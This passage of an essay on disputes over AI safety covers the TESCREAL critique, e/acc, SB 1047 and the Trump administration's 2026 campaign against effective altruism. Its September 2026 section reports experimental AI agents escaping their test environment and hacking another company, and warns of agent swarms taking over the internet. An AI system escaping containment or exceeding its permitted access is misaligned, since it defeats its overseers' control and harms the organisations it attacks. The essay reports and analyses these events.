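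Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025) summarises it section by section in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The argument begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics, and his followers, who wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. Julian Huxley, a biologist and early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1990s, a second wave of eugenicists hoped to improve people directly through genetic engineering, and Gebru and Torres see the seven ideologies as examples of this second-wave eugenics.

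Gebru and Torres then argue that these ideologies form one bundle. Their members overlap, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, were both early Extropians. Many members expect either paradise or doom, and AI could bring about either. Gebru and Torres also find the old eugenicists' attitudes surviving in the community's interest in IQ and in remarks by leading figures, such as Bostrom's 1996 email and his suggestion that if intellectually talented people keep having fewer children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Finally, billionaires who share some of these beliefs have put tens of billions of dollars behind them.

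Torres argues that the bundle explains the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, because its adherents see a superintelligent machine as the quickest way to the utopia they want. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but considers the ideology just as important.

Gebru and Torres also want researchers to build tools for defined purposes, because they consider "unscoped" systems inherently unsafe. Engineers can test a program for reading X-rays by using scans that doctors have already diagnosed, but nobody can draw up such a test for a system meant to do everything. This argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics or on transhumanism's influence at OpenAI, and many safety researchers would agree that companies can't test their models adequately.

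### Is it one bundle?

Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, thinks the idea is useful up to a point. Brennan argues that a medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. Similarly, an outsider can see that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions they rarely state. Both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future.

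Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Torres calls them the two ends of one worldview. If that worldview leads one person to build AI and another to try to ban it, it can explain why both think the technology is so important, but not why companies are building it. Scientists also hoped for generally intelligent machines in the 1950s, long before anyone used the name Extropian, and companies in China are pursuing the same goal with no obvious connection to these movements.

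Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", which makes guilt by association easy. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong would qualify. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met an adherent of cosmism, one of the seven.

A belief's eugenic ancestry doesn't show that it is false. Galton also invented the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. To discredit a present-day idea, critics have to show that the old prejudice still affects it. Bostrom's remarks are evidence that it affects the thinking of one very influential man, but they are weak evidence about thousands of effective altruists, whose largest funder has spent far more on other causes, including global health, than on AI.

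Brennan's main reply to Torres is that they disagree about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years, not on what they think about posthumans. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres therefore wants much the same policy as Yudkowsky, one of the main targets of the acronym.

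### Who decides which harms count?

Even if all these theories failed, ethics scholars could still object that a small, unrepresentative group was defining the danger for everyone. Gebru called effective altruists "overwhelmingly white male", and in the movement's own survey most respondents were white and most were men. The Stochastic Parrots statement named other people who should have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and people who spend all day screening disturbing output.

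In a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures. She used the word in a different sense from Bostrom's. Wang reads her remark as asking "safety for whom?", a reasonable question when governments are deciding which emergencies to hold a summit about.

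Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has given the usual answer that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, and extinction would kill the poor and the marginalised along with everyone else. But what to do first also depends on how likely extinction is and how much anyone can do about it.

In November 2026 Silva and Oduro examined whether AI safety research addressed race. They started from the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher who argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. They predicted that safety research would leave out harm to Black people, and said in advance which results would prove them wrong. They then used a language model to classify each paper based on its title and abstract.

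| Papers, 2020–2025 | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Include audits of AI systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race at all, six of them in passing.

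Part of this result comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics, which made a safety paper about race unlikely. Many safety papers also name no group of people because they study the inside of a neural network. Safety papers seldom deal with catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming, biological risk, dangerous capabilities or keeping AI systems under control, though much work of this kind appears in company reports and preprints, which the study left out.

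The gap remains if we count only papers that mention harm to people. At most two of those 246 safety papers, under 1%, substantially discussed race, compared with up to about 8% of the ethics papers. The comparison still depends on the definitions, but it shows that technical subject matter can't fully explain the gap.

The most telling cases are those in which a safety measure causes harm. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse is a faulty safety measure, yet the researchers published this finding as ethics. A safety team with more speakers of the dialect would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

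Company rules are similarly narrow. Most leading developers have published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. They cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set no limit for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee. Companies could justify starting with catastrophic risks on the grounds that many countries already ban discrimination, whereas few laws deal with an AI system that escapes control, but this is a poor reason to leave out other harms.

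### Have the two camps moved closer?

Some philosophers want to remove the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a terrorist's weapon. Researchers and officials would then judge each project on its merits, and experts on bias would take part when governments discuss safety.

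This would help with invitations and conference programmes, but it wouldn't settle the hardest disagreement, because judging a project on its merits requires estimating how likely each harm is. A funder who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and one who thinks the danger is imaginary will rank the same projects very differently.

Wang suggests a looser arrangement in which each group keeps its own meaning of "safety" and they work together where they can. A law that gave independent auditors access to new models would suit both groups. One auditor could check whether a model rejects qualified women, and another whether it conceals its capabilities. Müller and Spielkamp are less hopeful. They take long-term risks seriously but write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist calculations dominate.

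Judging by Silva and Oduro's figures, the two camps have published at the same conferences more often since 2023, but their ideas have converged less. The share of ethics papers appearing at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so more of them now appear at the general conferences where safety researchers publish. But the share of safety papers that mention harm to people rose only from 10.6% to 11.3%. Most researchers in each camp still write papers with others in the same camp.

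Campaigners may be moving faster than researchers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health. If safety groups take this advice, they will campaign on subjects that ethics scholars raised years ago. The scholars would gain rich allies but would have reason to doubt that those allies will stay, since effective altruists have already been accused of using one cause to recruit for another.

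## Accelerationists, investors and the Trump administration

While AI ethics scholars blamed effective altruists for speeding up AI, technology investors and later the Trump administration blamed them for trying to slow it down. The latter criticism started as a joke on Twitter in 2022, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was posting its own version of it.

### A philosophy invented on Twitter

At the end of May 2022, a Twitter user announced that he had "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys". According to Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture, a friend gave its name as effective accelerationism, or e/acc. One of the founders, who called himself Beff Jezos, wrote the next day that e/acc was what happens when engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) collects some early reactions.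 Several people asked what e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, also a critic of effective altruism, called its supporters "absolutely bonkers".

The name played on effective altruism and also referred to accelerationism, an older idea associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, that people should let capitalism and technology run faster instead of restraining them. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs computing hardware for AI. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presents e/acc as a "counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". "Doomer" here is a mostly hostile term for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.

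The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* observes that e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than what it supported, and that its main opponents were AI safety and effective altruism. This helped a group with no institutes or grants of its own, because it gave people who disliked effective altruism after the FTX fraud or the OpenAI board crisis a movement to join. Investors including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online names in solidarity. Another early sympathiser, Jim O'Neill, became deputy secretary of health in the second Trump administration.

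### Does physics favour acceleration?

The founders had a serious argument behind the jokes. Beff Jezos's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the process by which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. On this account, life emerged through that process.

The physics behind the theory is sound. If a small system at temperature T goes through a series of changes that releases heat Q, that series is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor of e<sup>Q/kT</sup>, where k is Boltzmann's constant. When Q is ten times kT, the factor is about 22,000. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very unlikely to reverse, and matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, can get locked into complicated arrangements.

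Verdon then extends this from cells to companies, markets and AI, which he says find and use energy on a larger scale. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him as writing that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into a "thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations".

The formula doesn't support this. It compares a change with its own reverse, so it can't be used to rank two different futures, such as one in which people survive the arrival of advanced AI and one in which they don't. It also gives no reason to hurry, because the laws of thermodynamics permit energy to be released slowly, as in a candle, or quickly, as in a bomb.

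Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people should help it. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a statement about what is the case does not by itself imply a statement about what ought to be. A forest fire releases in a day the energy that trees took decades to store, but that is no reason to start one. A hostile commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that supporters usually answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose.

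That answer replaces a moral claim with a prediction that undermines the movement. Acceleration doesn't need supporters if it is inevitable, and if people can choose to slow down, they need some other reason not to. Most investors would reject the principle's implication that a civilisation of machines that used more energy than ours would be an improvement on ours, even if no humans were left in it.

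Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles were probably relying on ordinary claims about history and policy rather than on thermodynamics. They believed that technology had made people richer and healthier, that past warnings of disaster had often been wrong, and that regulators would stifle AI as they had stifled nuclear power. These claims make a much better case for accelerationism than the thermodynamic argument does.

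### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen made that case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies. He argues that growth comes from technology, that markets direct it better than officials can, and that intelligence is the source of all progress. He lists Beff Jezos and another e/acc founder among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

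Andreessen also lists enemies, which he describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. Gebru and the effective altruists had spent a year arguing about whose concerns mattered more, and Andreessen rejected the concerns of both sides.

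The boldest claim in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Slowing AI may well cost lives, since better AI could find treatments sooner. But anyone who counts deaths from delay as murder also has to count deaths from haste as murder, and Andreessen assumes there will be few of those.

### Does fear protect the big companies?

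In an essay that June, Andreessen had borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American states banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it let them sell illegal liquor at high prices. Andreessen thought AI regulation had the same two kinds of supporter: people who sincerely feared AI, and company bosses who wanted the government to keep out competitors.

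Two researchers made similar charges in October 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying through fear. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI". Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, has since repeated the charge.

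This differs from the objection that licensing is too expensive for small firms. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a fault or switch the model off. A company that has published its model can do none of these things, because thousands of people have copies and can remove the safeguards. Any rule that requires continued control will therefore be harder for open-model developers to follow, whether or not it is meant to protect their competitors.

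The effect on competition is real, but it's weak evidence about motive, because a regulator who sincerely worried that terrorists might use a model would also want to control copies of it. LeCun and Ng also had interests of their own. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away to weaken rivals that charged for theirs, and Ng ran a fund that started AI companies.

### The fight over SB 1047

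In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The final version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down.

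Opponents said the shutdown rule would end open-source AI, since no developer can switch off other people's copies. Wiener amended the bill so that the rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. A developer would also not have been responsible for a version that somebody else had spent more than $10 million modifying. Start-ups still worried that large companies would stop publishing models for them to build on. Their fear was reasonable, because the original developer could still have been liable for cheaper modifications.

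Opponents also attacked the people behind the bill. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. LeCun wrote that the bill rested on an illusion promoted by "a handful of delusional think-tanks". Pirate Wires reported that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tested the safety of AI models and might gain customers from the law. Hendrycks then gave up his shares.

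The bill did have a link to effective altruism, but many of its supporters did not, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Anthropic supported it only faintly, after legislators had weakened it. This suggests that the largest companies did not expect SB 1047 to protect them from competition, which weakens the theory that fear of AI serves incumbents. Other proposals could still serve them, because a company may want a licence that keeps others out and still fight a law that lets the state sue it.

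Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a less strict bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. He didn't mention effective altruism in either decision, so there is little evidence that the label determined either outcome.

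### How the label became partisan

SB 1047 had divided Democrats, and Nancy Pelosi was among its opponents. The argument became more partisan after Donald Trump won the 2024 election with the support of Andreessen and other investors. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and revoked President Biden's AI order. Congress refused to stop the states from regulating AI, so Trump tried to stop them by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

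Sacks combined the charge of regulatory capture with the attack on effective altruism. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", after one of its founders published an essay about being afraid of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he also blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his phrase for the organisations that warned about the technology, many of them funded by effective altruists. By April 2026 he had left his White House post and launched an AI super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

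Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Merve Hickok, who runs the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that this money had polarised the subject. She said officials now either embraced AI safety or rejected it, and neglected AI's effects on civil rights.

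In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept limits. At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini). He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors from using its products.

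Hegseth's one serious point was that an elected government might not want a supplier to decide what its army can do. But a supplier is also free to refuse a contract, and people can object to mass surveillance or to weapons that choose their own targets without being effective altruists. Many civil liberties groups object to both. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California found one version of the government's designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld another version under a different law.

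### September 2026

The campaign against effective altruism followed a summer of alarming news. In July, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its experimental AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Employees of several AI companies then signed a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Senator Bernie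 Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk also asked the industry to slow down.

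Trump responded to calls for an AI slowdown on Sunday 13 September from his golf resort in Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), and predicted that the technology would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026).

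On Monday, Trump went further, writing that the idea of AI seizing control or wiping out humanity was a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

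Trump's posts about AI did not name effective altruism, but others did. The same Monday, The Free Press published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay by Shyam Sankar (2026), the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Sankar called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who believed they understood the future and could force everyone else to comply. By Tuesday, a Pentagon account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reports.

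*P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that a picture of Trump with a raised fist followed on Wednesday, with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". By Thursday 17 September, the posts had become a recognisable campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

The next week a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House, though some later reports called it a White House memo. He or she claimed that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and imaginary future people over the living, and that it had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo was aimed largely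 at Amodei, whose ties to the movement were labeled "The Anthropic knot". One senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

### What the labels leave out

The phrase "shrimp over families" has some basis. Effective altruists do think a foreigner's life matters as much as a fellow citizen's. Some also work on shrimp, because farms kill hundreds of billions of them a year, and even a small chance that they suffer would make their treatment a large problem. But the phrase also suggests that members would sacrifice a child to save a shrimp, and the movement's spending doesn't support that, since far more of its money has gone to global health than to shrimp. Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, replied that donors following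 the charity evaluator GiveWell had given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

The welfare of shrimp has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. The label also fits few of the people who were warning about AI that month, although two directors with ties to effective altruism had helped to fire Altman in 2023. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders had endorsed the same declaration on AI policy, and those four do not belong to a single movement.

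Calling the danger a hoax goes further than calling it unlikely, because it implies that people are lying. Some of Trump's own remarks also seem inconsistent with the hoax claim. He wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that there was something to stop. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, however, claims that Anthropic wants regulation because it will profit. The same rules can't both enrich the company and ruin it, so at least one of these explanations must be wrong.

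### Who stands to gain

Money gives nearly everyone in this dispute a reason to prefer one answer.

| Who | Position | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposes most limits on developing AI | Owns shares in many AI companies |
| Verdon | Wants the fastest possible progress | His company designs AI hardware |
| Nvidia | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the risks are overblown | Sells the chips |
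| Palantir | Its technology chief attacks effective altruism | Sells AI software to the American armed forces |
| Anthropic | Wants more oversight of all AI companies | Gains if rules cost rivals more; loses if they slow its own products |
| Moskovitz and Tallinn | Fund AI safety research | Early investors in Anthropic |

Even an anonymous Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" had invested in an AI company. Torres and Williams distrust the movement because of its ties to Anthropic, but neither shares the investors' enthusiasm for AI.

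A speaker's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check the argument, but doesn't make it wrong. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Huang would be expected to dismiss the danger, while a company preparing to sell shares would normally avoid telling buyers that its industry should slow down. Amodei's essay is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity, although a slowdown that applied to everyone might leave Anthropic's competitive position intact.

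### Would slowing down help China?

The administration's main argument is about China, and it deserves a better answer than the hoax claim does. If China's leaders would use advanced AI to dominate other countries, an American slowdown could be dangerous even if it made American systems safer.

The danger of slowing down alone depends on the size of a country's lead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and halves its pace for a year while China carries on as before. It loses six months and stays three months ahead. If it halves its pace for two years, it ends up three months behind. So a country can slow down somewhat on its own if it has a long lead, but not if it has hardly any.

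Altman answered that governments should slow down together, and he asked for American help with international coordination. A joint slowdown would require a way to check that China was complying, and nobody has yet shown that such checks would work. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would let nothing stand in the way of AI, but he did not say where Xi had announced this.

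The China argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system first will control it. If Amodei is right about the danger, the first country to build an uncontrollable system would lose too. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already think the technology can be controlled. It also applies poorly to effective altruists as a group, since many of them support strict controls on selling advanced chips to China.

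### What would delay cost?

Trump calls AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and a slowdown would cost money. Technology shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation, argues that a ban would also hold back medicine and science.

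The table quantifies Andreessen's point about lost lives. It shows how much a slowdown that delays AI's medical benefits by two years would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to save more of today's eight billion people than would die because of the delay.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Lives lost to a two-year delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million | 0.025 percentage points |
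| 10 million | 20 million | 0.25 percentage points |
| 30 million | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

About 60 million people die each year, so the last row assumes that AI would quickly prevent half of all deaths. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, the median in the survey of researchers, would then need the delay to remove about a seventh of that risk. Under the first row's assumptions, removing 0.5% of it would be enough. The calculation ignores future generations, so it doesn't depend on longtermism.

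Nobody knows whether a two-year slowdown would achieve this. It might if researchers spent the time learning to control AI, but it might achieve nothing or make things worse if they just waited or a less careful developer took the lead. The growth argument is a good one against a delay with no plan, but it is much weaker against rules that would slow development only a little. ITIF itself recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems, which most AI safety groups would welcome.

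### Who elected the effective altruists?

Sankar's comparison with Lenin is absurd as a claim about methods, since effective altruists have no police or army. But it reflects a fair complaint that a small network of donors and researchers has had far more influence over AI policy than its numbers would justify, often without the public knowing who paid.

Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, argues that effective altruists planned the September alarm, using the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016. Encode's supporters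 include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

These connections are real, but several of the others are weak. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley started there in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so his work there hardly suggests a plot to slow it. Wang also points out that a congressman who had received donations from Anthropic introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The break-in was front-page news, however, and a politician could respond to it without belonging to a secret network.

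The evidence shows that people with shared beliefs and some shared funders organised a public letter, which named the two groups that helped. That is ordinary campaigning, and the super PACs on the other side do it with more money. The best remedy for hidden influence is disclosure by everyone who pays for advocacy, journalism or staff in Congress. Sankar also claims that effective altruists want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, but they agree with most Americans on government regulation of AI, which the majority supports in surveys reported by the Inquirer.

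### Is the danger exaggerated?

Many people with no connection to the administration are also skeptical of predictions of AI doom. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The distinction is useful because someone can want careful testing and still think extinction is far-fetched. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless engineering. In his account, OpenAI took a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* suggests that companies and commentators have learned to exploit the public's taste for frightening stories.

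The Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to the whole species. This is consistent with the survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, because a danger can be significant without being imminent. The experts' view does count against the most confident warnings. Coxon wrote that some people in the field thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, but no measurement can confirm such a forecast in advance. Amodei's prediction about the internet is more useful because anyone can check it by September 2027.

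If Newport's explanation is correct, it does not help opponents of regulation, because safety rules are meant for companies that can carelessly cause a serious cyberattack with fairly ordinary technology.

Some critics attacked Coxon himself rather than his argument. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* claims that he was new to Anthropic, had no impressive technical background and "clearly arrived" intending to quit. By his own account, Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he wouldn't be new to the subject even if he had joined Anthropic recently. The article gives no evidence that he planned to leave. Hubinger, who runs alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him, so doubts about Coxon's seniority do little to discredit his view.

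### What the polls show

Forlini reports that public hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its campaign, and cites the *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This does not necessarily mean that the attacks failed, or that they backfired by advertising the danger.

The polls can't show what effect the campaign had, because nobody knows what people would have thought without it. In the same few weeks, Americans heard about runaway agents, a resignation that reached 100 million people, and three famous executives asking to slow down. Concern might have risen even more if the president had said nothing.

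Public concern about AI had also risen before. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Most of that increase came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any politician had mentioned effective altruism.

A national average can also hide a successful campaign. Suppose two fifths of the public are Republicans, and the share of them concerned about AI falls from 55% to 50% because they trust Trump, while the share among everyone else rises from 60% to 72% because of the news. The overall figure rises from 58% to about 63%, even though the attacks worked on the people they were meant for. Instead of trying to change the public's mind, officials may have wanted to keep Republican legislators from supporting regulation, or to damage Anthropic before it sold shares.

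Opinion about effective altruism is a separate matter. Singer cites The Economist's finding that a majority of people familiar with effective altruism's principles support it. Those people are a minority of the public, and few would object to doing as much good as possible. Someone could like that principle and fear AI but still consider the movement a "wacky cult", to use the New York Post's phrase.

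An experiment could better measure the campaign's effect. Researchers could show the Pentagon's posts to a random half of a large sample and something unrelated to the other half, then ask everyone about AI, effective altruism and regulation, and ask again a month later. Reporting the results for Republicans separately would show whether the campaign changed the views of its intended audience.

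## How people and organisations distanced themselves

After FTX collapsed, many effective altruists who worked on AI stopped using the movement's name and said only that they worked on AI safety. Nobody has counted them, but by 2025 one member was comparing the trend to a tidal wave. The name had become a handicap for anyone who wanted to hire engineers or advise a senator. Americans who knew about both FTX and effective altruism rated the movement far lower than those who knew only about the movement, and many people in technology blamed it for the attempt to remove Sam Altman.

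### What the Amodeis said

When Wired asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, about effective altruism in 2025, she said that she was no expert on it, that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement. He rejects the word "doomer" too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* describes a podcast interview in which he defended his warnings and said that his father's death from an illness in 2006 was a driving force behind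 his views on AI.

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were closer than these answers suggest. Both Amodeis began giving to GiveWell in their twenties, and Dario wrote a guest post for its blog. He and Askell, who was once married to William MacAskill, were both early signers of the Giving What We Can pledge. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell. Their 2017 wedding page described them both as excited about effective altruism and asked for donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. Anthropic hired Karnofsky to work on safety strategy in January 2025 without announcing it. A spokesperson confirmed the hire to Fortune (2025) after he had updated his LinkedIn profile.

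Daniela Amodei may well have been truthful when she said she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism". The movement has no membership list, and people can give to its charities for years without joining anything. Her claim to know little about it is much harder to believe. The term was hardly outdated, since attendance at the movement's conferences was rising that year.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave a more balanced description on the movement's forum. The employee knew many colleagues who felt the same way, and thought the company was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, though not nearly as close as the movement's own organisations. The employee wouldn't have said what Amodei and Askell said, but thought readers were judging them harshly for a few sentences a journalist had selected.

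In a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without belonging to a party. This comparison fits the record better, while still letting her reject the effective altruist label. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that Anthropic's co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which is also consistent with her comparison.

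The Trump adviser's memo, by contrast, overstated Dario Amodei's role when it named him among the people who "built" the effective altruist network. He was an early donor and adviser, but not a founder.

### Open Philanthropy's new name

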